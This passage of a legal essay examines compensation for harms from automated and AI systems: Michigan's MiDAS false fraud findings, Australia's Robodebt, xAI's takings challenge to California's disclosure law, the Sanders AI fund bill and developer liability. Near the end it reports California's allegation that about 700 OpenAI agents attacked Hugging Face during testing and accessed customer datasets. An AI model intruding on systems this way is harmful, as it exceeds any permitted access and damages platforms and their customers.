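Michigan's unemployment agency had no right to much of the money it seized between 2013 and 2015, whereas the pipeline company in *Hoffmann* had legal authority to take the ranchers' land and the dispute was over what it owed them. A computer system had wrongly accused thousands of people in Michigan of cheating on their benefits, and the agency took wages and tax refunds to collect money they did not owe. Some of these people eventually won compensation, but not under a takings clause.

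### How the system found fraud

Michigan had reasons to look harder for fraud. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr writes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired private firms to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began taking claims in October 2013.

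The most detailed account of how MiDAS worked is in *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit against two of those firms. The system compared the wages employers had paid with what people had told the agency when they claimed benefits. If the two didn't match, it sent them a questionnaire. They had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic mail and 14 if they used paper.

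MiDAS could not determine what anyone had intended, but if she missed the deadline, it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said that she hadn't given false information on purpose.

Many of the mismatches came from a practice called income spreading, in which the agency averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Spread over all thirteen weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed to be unemployed. (The numbers are invented.)

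The lawsuits alleged that many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency posted it to online accounts they had stopped using when their benefits ended. The questionnaire also didn't warn them that the agency would treat a failure to respond as fraud, although an earlier version had.

After finding fraud, MiDAS issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and a bill for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill came to $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty. People had 30 days to appeal. If they didn't appeal or pay, MiDAS arranged for state and federal tax authorities to hand over their refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

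Staff could take over at almost any stage, but nobody had to. The agency's records for another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, show cases going from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. When staff did decide a case, they applied the same rules as the software, so they were not much of a check on it. One of the private firms, the consultancy CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the computer's recommendations. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody listened.

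The agency's director turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. That November, the U.S. Department of Labor formally found that the practice had violated federal regulations. In a separate federal settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings.

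### How often it was wrong

The agency initially estimated that MiDAS's automatic decisions had affected more than 40,000 people. The two main figures for how many of its findings were wrong each leave some people out.

The better-known figure is that 93% of the 22,000 MiDAS fraud findings that Michigan's Auditor General reviewed did not involve fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling. Carr and others give this as the error rate of the whole system. However, the appeals court was deciding whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether its factual claims were true, and the district court still called the 93% figure "alleged" two years later.

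The other figure comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017). Partway through a review of 28,000 cases, the agency had checked 14,454 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. It attributed 72% of the reversals to income spreading. It had to drop such cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and employers often didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have been working while they claimed benefits.

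A finding of no fraud also doesn't mean the person was entitled to the money. Mendyk admitted she had reported the wrong wages, but said it was an honest mistake. She might have had to repay some of her benefits without owing the penalty. Still, even by the lower figure, the agency accused thousands of people of fraud and could not support the accusations.

### Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency

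Grant Bauserman collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and billed him $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it admitted that he had been eligible, and it later returned his money. The agency also took Teddy Broe's refunds, after sending its notices to an online account he no longer used, and returned them later.

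Bauserman sued on September 9, 2015, and Broe joined him. They argued that the state had violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, which requires fair procedures before the state deprives someone of property. They said the agency had not told people what it suspected them of or given them a real chance to answer before it took their money.

The courts first had to decide whether the claims were filed in time. People had six months to bring such a claim, and the agency argued that the period began with its fraud notice, which would have excluded both men. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began when the agency first took someone's money. This allowed Bauserman and Broe to proceed, but it excluded a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, and everyone else whose first seizure came before March 9, 2015, when MiDAS had already been running for 17 months.

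The agency also argued that the men couldn't sue for damages because state law already let people appeal decisions about their benefits. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Cavanagh reasoned that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Courts can therefore award damages when the state violates the constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. An appeal over benefits wasn't adequate because the men were challenging the way the agency had taken their property.

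Justice Viviano, in dissent, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. He had a point about the text, since a takings clause explicitly promises compensation and Michigan's due process clause doesn't mention money. But if the dissenters had won, Bauserman would have had no claim under the constitution for any harm he suffered while the state held his refund.

The court decided only that the men could seek damages if they proved their allegations. The state agreed in October 2022 to settle for $20 million, so they never had to prove them. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported how many people the settlement covered.

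| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Affected, by the agency's first estimate | About 40,000 |
| Eligible for the settlement | 8,205 |
| Filed a claim | 3,206 |
| Approved for an extra award for hardship | 969 |

After lawyers' fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for these 3,206 people. The settlement set aside $8.8 million of that for economic losses, or roughly $2,700 each. The hardship awards, for events such as bankruptcy or eviction, averaged $4,131. The claimants' lawyers said everyone would receive more than the state had seized from them. MIRS reported at the time that the awards should go out before April 2024.

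People excluded by the deadline got nothing from the settlement, though they could still get a refund if the agency's own review cleared them. Someone whose tax refund the state took in February 2015 may have suffered as much as someone who lost hers in April. The short deadline is also hard to defend in this case because the complaint was that the agency had failed to tell people what was happening. The 2019 ruling made the deadline less harsh, since people are more likely to notice a missing tax refund than a message in an old account.

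### Paying for a lawful act and putting right a wrong

A takings clause requires the state to pay for property it is allowed to take. If a town needs a farmer's field for a road, it may keep the field once it has paid him. Michigan was in a different position when it took Bauserman's tax refund. If he had committed fraud, the state could keep the money and owe him nothing; otherwise, it had to give the money back. Keeping the refund and paying him its fair market value would make no sense in either case, since the fair market value of $1,000 in cash is $1,000.

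This also explains why the agency should have heard from people before it took their money. After *Knick*, an owner can sue as soon as the government takes her property without paying, but courts generally won't stop the taking if she can get compensation afterwards. That is tolerable when the two sides disagree only about the price, but when they disagree about whether the state has any right to the property, the owner needs a chance to respond before the state takes it.

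Compensation for a wrong can also cover more kinds of loss than compensation for a taking. When a city condemns a shop, the owner usually gets nothing for her lost business. If the state wrongly takes a woman's wages and her landlord then evicts her, refunding the wages doesn't make up for the eviction. The hardship awards in Michigan were meant to cover losses like this.

Refunds are a weak deterrent too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency wrongly collects $3,000 from each of 1,000 people, and only 400 ask for it back. The agency returns $1.2 million and keeps $1.8 million. Even if it repaid all 1,000, it would lose only its administrative costs. An agency that must also compensate people for the evictions and bankruptcies it causes has more reason to check its accusations first.

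A mistake doesn't always make a seizure unlawful. The police who wrecked Amy Hadley's home in South Bend were wrong about where their suspect was. If their mistake was reasonable and the search was lawful, a court has nothing to reverse, and a takings claim may be her best hope of payment. The Pung family said they had never owed the tax for which Isabella County sold their house, but by the time they reached the U.S. Supreme Court, they were arguing about how much the county had to pay them.

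The same distinction helps decide which precedent fits an AI system. If a state uses AI to detect benefit fraud and the system accuses innocent people, MiDAS is the better guide. The state should reverse the decisions, return the money and pay for the harm that followed. If a company releases a translation system that works well and breaks no law, translators may lose income, but there is no mistake to reverse. Takings arguments are then more relevant, because they concern whether people who gain from a lawful act should pay those who lose by it.

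But MiDAS mostly did work as intended. The agency had designed it to treat any failure to answer a questionnaire as fraud, so the fault was in the agency's rules. The test should therefore be whether anyone had the right to impose the loss, rather than whether the software followed its instructions. The district court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but it doesn't matter much how advanced the software is.

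### Suing the companies that built it

In March 2017 Cahoo and others sued agency officials and several contractors in federal court, in what became *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. Two contractors stayed in the case longest: FAST Enterprises, which supplied and configured the software, and CSG, which managed the project. The plaintiffs sued under the same civil rights statute as Rose Mary Knick, so they had to show state action, meaning that the companies' conduct counted as the government's.

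A company doesn't become a state actor just by selling to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that even getting nearly all its income from the state doesn't by itself make a private school a state actor. A company can become one by performing a function that belongs to the state, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, interprets this narrowly. Its examples are running elections, operating a company town and using eminent domain, as pipeline companies do. A company can also become a state actor if it and the government are closely entwined in the conduct that caused the harm.

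The district court found that both companies met this last test. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), it noted that their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered informally to an agency manager. FAST had also trained agency staff and agreed to develop templates for the agency's letters. FAST replied that it had only supplied software under a contract. The agency had written the rules for finding fraud. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST had helped word the forms, and the court left that dispute for a trial.

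This approach makes a company's liability depend partly on how it worked with the agency. A firm that sold the same software without working in the agency's offices would have had a better defense, although its product could have done as much harm. An AI company that sells a finished model to a state agency might also have this defense, at least against constitutional claims.

Deciding how much blame a contractor deserves can also be difficult. CSG recommended human review, which might have prevented many false accusations. But it also recommended spreading income when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied good information, and changing a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

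In 2019 the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim against the agency's officials proceed, because earlier cases already required notice and a hearing before the state cut off someone's benefits. But the district court then refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused, which left only a few individual claims. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two remaining supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (available on FindLaw).

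The supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. By then it was clear that the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost ongoing benefits. The agency had sent them notices and given them a chance to appeal, then taken their money months or years later. No earlier case had held that such notices were inadequate, so the court didn't need to decide whether they were.

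The claims against FAST and CSG were pending until January 2024, when the four plaintiffs dropped them in return for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies denied responsibility and said they would have won at trial. No appeals court reviewed the ruling that the companies were state actors, so it may persuade other courts but doesn't bind them.

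### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over two-week periods and compared the results with what people had reported when claiming benefits. Anyone who couldn't explain a difference received a debt notice. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) found that the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government later refunded debts it had collected and reduced others to zero. It also paid A$112 million under a settlement that the court approved in 2021.

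A public inquiry then released documents that supported a more serious claim, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. Officials' state of mind doesn't affect the compensation owed for a condemned house, but it helped Robodebt's victims win a second settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Those who had repaid an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving a loss, or they can submit evidence and ask for more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said the fixed payments should arrive by March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will have to wait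 until at least mid-2028.

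## xAI v. Bonta: AI companies claiming compensation from the state

The victims of Michigan's and Australia's automated systems won their money under laws other than a takings clause. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, invokes the clause itself, arguing that California would take its property by making it describe the data it trains the models on.

### What California wants to know

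California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems that produce text, images or other content and that developers have released in California since the start of 2022. The summary must address 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted work or personal information (Popular AI 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

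xAI set out its objections in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It says the details of its datasets are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that the owner has tried to keep secret. What the owner of a secret has is mainly a right to keep others out. xAI therefore compares AB 2013 to the California rule that let union organizers onto farms, which the Supreme Court treated as an automatic taking. Once the information is public, the right is gone.

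xAI also argues that it would win under the three *Penn Central* factors. It began investing in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and it says disclosure would destroy the value of its secrets. It thinks the main beneficiaries would be its competitors, because ordinary users can't judge a model from a list of datasets.

xAI uses the example of developers collecting legal data to show why sources matter. Most will use the courts' own websites, but one may also use a less obvious archive and end up with a better model. If that developer has to name the archive, the others can use it too.

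It is unclear whether AB 2013 requires that much detail. The developer in this example might satisfy the law by writing that it used public legal records. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that a company can say it filters its data without revealing how, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. xAI also posted a short, general summary, but it fears California will demand more.

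On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that details about datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too general and abstract. xAI could probably have been more specific without making its secrets public, because courts can review such evidence in private, and xAI's own motion cites court orders that keep AI training data confidential in other lawsuits.

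The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal is only about temporary relief, and xAI also argues that the law violates free speech and is too vague, so the decision may not settle much about takings.

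If the courts do reach the *Penn Central* factors, a lot may depend on what xAI could reasonably have expected. Hattingh thinks xAI had little reason to count on secrecy in 2023, because the rules for AI were only beginning to take shape and California already required disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides. This is plausible, but it fits badly with the Ohio earthquake case, where a company lost because its industry was already heavily regulated. If owners should expect new rules whether or not their industry is already regulated, this factor will hardly ever help them.

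xAI's claim is better for models it released before California passed the law. A developer that dislikes AB 2013 can keep its next model out of California, but it can't undo a release from 2023.

### Pesticides and cigarettes

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that the Takings Clause covers trade secrets. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to submit research on it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which could then use that research to assess a competitor's product. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that the Court required compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep it secret. Companies that submitted data after 1978 had no claim, because they knew the EPA might use it and had chosen to submit it in return for permission to sell.

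California never promised xAI that it would keep information about training data confidential. xAI relies instead on general state and federal trade secret laws, which are a weaker basis for expecting secrecy. But Monsanto had given its research to the government in exchange for a benefit, while xAI has kept its information private and California wants xAI to disclose it directly to the public.

That makes the case more like *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. Musser says no other court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why the law was invalid. One thought disclosure destroyed the secret's entire value, which automatically made it a taking. The other thought this rule about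 total losses applied only to land, but that the law still failed under *Penn Central*.

The decision doesn't bind courts in California, and AB 2013 may survive because it requires only a high-level summary, which is much less specific than a cigarette's formula. But the decision should worry anyone who wants stricter AI disclosure laws. Disclosures that reveal more about how a company built its model may be more useful to outside researchers, but they are also more likely to contain trade secrets.

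### Writing a safer disclosure law

Musser suggests several ways for legislatures to reduce this risk. One is to follow *Monsanto* and avoid promising secrecy. A state that licenses AI models can require developers to submit information and tell them from the start that the state may publish it. Some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim. Others argue that a state can't make a company give up its property rights to get a license.

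Another option is to create a process for claiming compensation. Under the pesticide law, a competitor that relied on another company's data had to offer to pay for it, and an arbitrator set the price if the two couldn't agree. The Massachusetts law had no process for compensation, so the court threw out the whole statute. Suppose a developer claims that a disclosure law cost it $500 million. With a process like the pesticide law's, an arbitrator might decide that the real loss was $2 million, and the law would stay in force for everyone else while the two sides argued.

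The state would still have to fund the $2 million. Oregon's counties had a process for claims but no money to pay them, so they waived their rules instead. The pesticide law avoided this problem by charging the companies that gained from the data, which fits the beneficiary-pays reading of *Armstrong*. California couldn't easily do the same, because any competitor can read a public summary and nobody would know which ones had used it.

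A state could also let developers report to a regulator instead of the public, an option Hattingh mentions. This would keep the information from competitors, but journalists and outside researchers couldn't check it. California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risks from AI, exempts trade secrets altogether. That should prevent most takings claims, but it gives companies a reason to call embarrassing information a trade secret.

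### Half of every large AI company

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would require much more from AI companies than summaries of training data. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics. They would pay in new shares until the US Treasury held half of each company.

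American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government. Someone with 10 of the original shares would keep them but own 5% of the company instead of 10%. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the government an equal number.

A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put its representatives on each company's board. They could put goals such as worker welfare and public safety ahead of profits. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judges the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill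 will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't act on it.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published about two weeks before Sanders released the bill's text, Ilya Somin argued that the plan is an obvious taking. Shares are private property, so the government has to pay for those it seizes, just as it would have to pay for half of someone's house. The final bill creates new shares instead of seizing existing ones, but this shouldn't matter much. If it did, a government could take 99% of any company without compensation by making it issue enough new shares.

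If the takings objection succeeded, it would defeat the plan's purpose, because Congress would have to pay about $7 trillion in fair market value for a fund worth $7 trillion.

### Who made the models valuable?

In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a speech to the Senate on June 1, Sanders (2026) said that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people "without permission, without acknowledgement, and without compensation". He compared this work to the oil whose profits Norway and Alaska put into public funds.

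This is a serious reply to Somin. If much of a model's value comes from work the company never paid for, its shareholders have a weaker claim to all of that value than a family has to its house. On the beneficiary-pays reading, the companies should pay for the work of others that they gained from.

Somin answers that nearly everything people make relies on knowledge they got from others, so the same argument could justify confiscating almost anything. He adds that if companies used creative work illegally, its owners should sue for damages. Under the government's fund, an illustrator whose drawings helped train a model would get the same $1,000 as someone who has never published anything.

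The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because Alaska owned the oil before any company drilled for it, whereas the government doesn't own people's novels. The bill also covers chip and robot makers, which may not have trained a model on anybody's writing. Sanders's premise supports charging AI developers something for what they used, but it doesn't explain why the charge should be half of the company or why a chip maker should pay it.

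### Does it help to call it a tax?

Governments don't owe compensation for taxes, presumably one reason the bill calls the transfer an excise tax. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* says the bill puts its authors' own proposal for an equity tax into practice. Somin replies that the label can't matter, because otherwise a city could take a house and call it a tax payable in land.

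He is right about the label, but the bill has more in common with a tax than his example suggests. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year and pays it all out to shareholders. A 50% tax on profits would give the government $5 billion a year, and so would owning half the shares. Congress could almost certainly impose the tax without compensating anyone, even though the share price would fall sharply. It isn't obvious why the owners should have a constitutional right to payment only when the government takes shares.

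The strongest argument against treating the bill as a tax is that it also takes control from shareholders. A profits tax leaves them in charge of the company, while Sanders wants the government to have voting shares and equal representation on the board. Those powers raise no revenue. A version of the bill with nonvoting shares would be much easier to defend as a tax, but it would not give the public a say in how the companies develop AI, the first benefit Sanders named in his speech.

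Courts might still reject the milder version. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* (1916), the Supreme Court left open the possibility that a tax could be so arbitrary that it was really confiscation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with a stake in AI, which would raise no takings problem if companies gave their shares voluntarily.

### Blocking a model

In October 2026 Anthropic urged California's governor to let the state seek court orders against dangerous AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). If a developer had spent $1 billion training a model and a court then blocked it, would the state owe the developer compensation?

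The state probably would not have to compensate the developer if the model was really dangerous. The Court in *Lucas* said that a state could order the removal of a nuclear plant on an earthquake fault without paying. It also said that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that a new rule might make their property worthless. Musser adds that courts often excuse governments from paying when they act in an emergency or to protect public health. Compensation would also create moral hazard, because a developer that expected to get its $1 billion back would have less reason to check for dangers before training.

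The developer's claim would be stronger if the state had licensed the model, encouraged the company to spend more on it, and then changed its mind without learning anything new about the model's risks. Germany had to compensate power companies for some of their spending in a similar situation. A state could reduce the risk of owing compensation by stating in each license the conditions for withdrawing it.

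### Who gets to use the clause

The Takings Clause protects people who own something valuable, whether or not they are powerful. A translator who loses half her income to an AI system has no claim under it. But the company that made the system owns its trade secrets, and its shareholders own their shares, so they can at least ask a court for compensation if the state restrains the company.

The compensation a state might owe also grows with the size of the company. A rule that lowers a company's value by 1% costs the owners of a $10 million business $100,000, and the owners of a $1 trillion business $10 billion. Most such rules aren't takings, and a state would usually win. But a legislature may drop a good rule if it isn't sure the state would win and the state could owe $10 billion. A company that large can also afford to keep the case going for years.

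Denying the clause's protection to rich companies would be a poor solution. The ranchers in North Dakota and the Pung family in Michigan relied on the same clause, and a court that let the state take shares from xAI without paying would make it easier to take land from them. Giving people like the translator their own claim would be fairer, but that claim would have to come from another law.

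## What AI developers and AI agents would owe under these rules

No court has made an AI developer pay just compensation for losses that its system lawfully caused. The takings clause binds governments and bodies that use government powers, so applying its rules to a private developer is only an analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on which features of government the developer shares.

### How far a developer resembles a government

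*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) reviews scholarship that compares technology firms with states. One precedent is the British East India Company, which by the nineteenth century had its own army and collected taxes. Some scholars think the largest technology firms now hold similar power over the people who depend on their platforms. Others doubt that these firms will replace states but worry they could grow rich enough to capture or ignore them.

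The case for compensation depends on near-governmental reach, which is the ability to impose losses on many people who have not agreed to them and cannot easily avoid them. This is narrower than the wealth and political influence that much of the debate is about, and even a fairly small developer can have it. If one AI system plans the routes of most trucks in a region, it affects every business beside the road. The owners may never have signed its terms of service, so they have no subscription to cancel. The system's users may gain from the same change that costs those owners money, much as drivers gain from a road that crosses a farmer's field.

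An AI developer doesn't have public authority. Unlike a city, it has no right to take a field against the owner's wishes, and offering money afterwards doesn't give it that right.

Like a pipeline company, an AI developer does not face elections. The people harmed by its decisions therefore have fewer other ways to protect themselves, which strengthens the case for compensating them.

The most serious difference is that a developer can't tax anyone. Under the Armstrong principle, the whole public should share the burden. A city can do that by raising everyone's taxes slightly, and the East India Company, which also collected taxes, could have done the same. An AI developer can only raise its prices, which its customers may refuse to pay.

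### Forty warehouses

Suppose the routing system moves a region's freight from an old highway to a faster road. The shipping firms that use it gain $10 million in total. Forty people who own warehouses on the old highway lose $100,000 each, or $4 million, so the efficiency gain is $6 million. Settlement costs would be $1 million. Demoralization costs would be $2 million, mainly because other owners would stop investing near roads that the system might empty. (All the numbers are invented.)

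Under current US law, the developer would almost certainly owe nothing. It isn't a government, and it hasn't taken the warehouses. Tort law wouldn't help the owners either. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the general rule that nobody has a duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely economic loss. The owners would probably get nothing even if the state had moved the traffic by building an expressway.

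The Armstrong principle favors the owners more. Forty people bear a heavy loss so that a whole region can have cheaper freight, which is unfair on the equal-burdens reading. But under that reading the public should pay, and the developer isn't the public. On the beneficiary-pays reading, the shipping firms should pay, and they could pay $4 million and still be well ahead. Lee's distinction between means and side effects weakens the owners' claim because their loss is a side effect. The new road would save just as much fuel if the warehouses had kept their customers. The principle therefore supports payment, but less firmly than it does for someone whose land lies under the road.

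Under Michelman's rule, the developer should pay, because the $1 million in settlement costs is less than the $2 million of harm from not paying. The change then leaves a net gain of $5 million.

A version of Oregon's pay-or-waive rule would make the developer either pay the owners or restore the old routes. Paying would cost it $5 million, including the expense of settling claims. It will pay if it can collect that much from the shipping firms, which have gained $10 million. If it earns only $3 million from the system, it will restore the old routes, and the region will lose an improvement worth having. Oregon's counties were in much the same position.

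Under the German approach, there would be no expropriation because nobody has acquired the warehouses. If parliament had authorized the system, a court would ask whether the burden on the owners was excessive. They have mostly lost future business that nobody promised them, like the extra profits Germany's power companies hoped to earn from the 2010 extension. Most owners would probably get nothing, but an owner might recover part of what she spent on new loading docks if officials had recently encouraged her to build them.

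Now suppose the warehouses' records are in a mess and settlement costs are $3 million.

| Rule | Settlement costs of $1 million | Settlement costs of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Current US law | No payment | No payment |
| Armstrong principle | $4 million, with some doubt | The same |
| Michelman's rule | $4 million | No payment |
| Oregon's rule | $4 million if the developer can collect $5 million from users, otherwise the old routes | $4 million if it can collect $7 million, otherwise the old routes |
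| German approach | Perhaps part of some owners' recent spending | The same |

The owners have lost as much as before, but the result changes outright only under Michelman's rule. It is now cheaper to leave the owners unpaid, and the net gain is $4 million. Under Oregon's rule, the result changes only for a developer that can collect between $5 million and $7 million.

Michelman's rule is awkward to apply to an AI developer, because the developer has some control over settlement costs. A routing system, for example, already records which trucks used to stop at which warehouse. If the developer keeps those records and shares them, valuing the claims may be cheap. If it deletes them, valuing the claims becomes expensive, and under the rule the developer owes nothing. The rule should therefore use what settlement would cost with reasonable record-keeping.

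The warehouse owners' loss is also unusually simple. People already attribute several kinds of loss to AI, and these need different treatment.

### Accidents and intrusions

An AI system can injure someone or break into a computer even when its developer wanted neither. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this is too narrow. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts ask whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, they would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model.

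Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. The law already does this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. This is the part of tort law closest to the takings clause, because the blaster may go ahead without the neighbors' consent and has done nothing wrong, but must still pay if a flying rock breaks a window.

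Damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe so large that the developer would go bankrupt before paying for it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. In one example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

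Using punitive damages this way works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that they could account for harms up to 1,000 times larger than a company could insure if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times larger if there were ten. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and many are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victim's actual loss. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. He would also make developers of potentially dangerous systems buy insurance, so that an insurer has to assess the risk before anyone deploys the system.

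In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI can benefit many people who never pay its developer. Suppose a system earns its developer $5 million, gives outsiders $100 million in benefits and causes $8 million of accidents despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the accidents, so it loses $3 million and withdraws a system that does far more good than harm. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing because it took reasonable care, so it keeps the system running and the victims bear the $8 million.

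Weil replies that the government should subsidize the benefits rather than let developers ignore the harms. This is the better policy if a legislature will pay the subsidy, but a court that adopts strict liability can't order the subsidy or ensure that a legislature enacts it. Under negligence, by contrast, accident victims help support a useful technology that everyone else gets for less than its full cost, which is hard to reconcile with either reading of *Armstrong*.

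Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them. This problem seems greatest under Weil's punitive damages, because a developer's own estimate of a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government or independent experts to check developers' work in advance. For harm that has already happened, he suggests a middle course. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take her case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

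Insurance may help less than Weil hopes. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that some participants thought insurers had done little to improve their customers' cybersecurity and doubted that AI insurers would do better without good data on the risks.

States have begun to test some of these theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its claims included strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California sued the company on November 16 over a July intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days while OpenAI was testing experimental models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five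 customer datasets.

California makes two main legal claims. It alleges that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair business practices, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

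In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that internet users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This resembles the Armstrong principle in reverse, because California thinks the public is bearing a company's cost, whereas the suppliers in *Armstrong* bore the public's.

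But California isn't suing for just compensation. If its allegations are true, OpenAI had no right to expose Hugging Face to the attack, so Michigan's wrongful seizures are the closer precedent. Paying Hugging Face a fair price would not entitle OpenAI to let its agents attack it again.

### Books and drawings

Developers have already paid some of the people whose work they used. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books before lawyers' fees. A federal judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment, but that fair use didn't cover Anthropic's library of pirated copies. The settlement therefore resolved a claim about piracy and didn't set a price for training. A developer that bought one copy of each book might have owed the authors nothing more.

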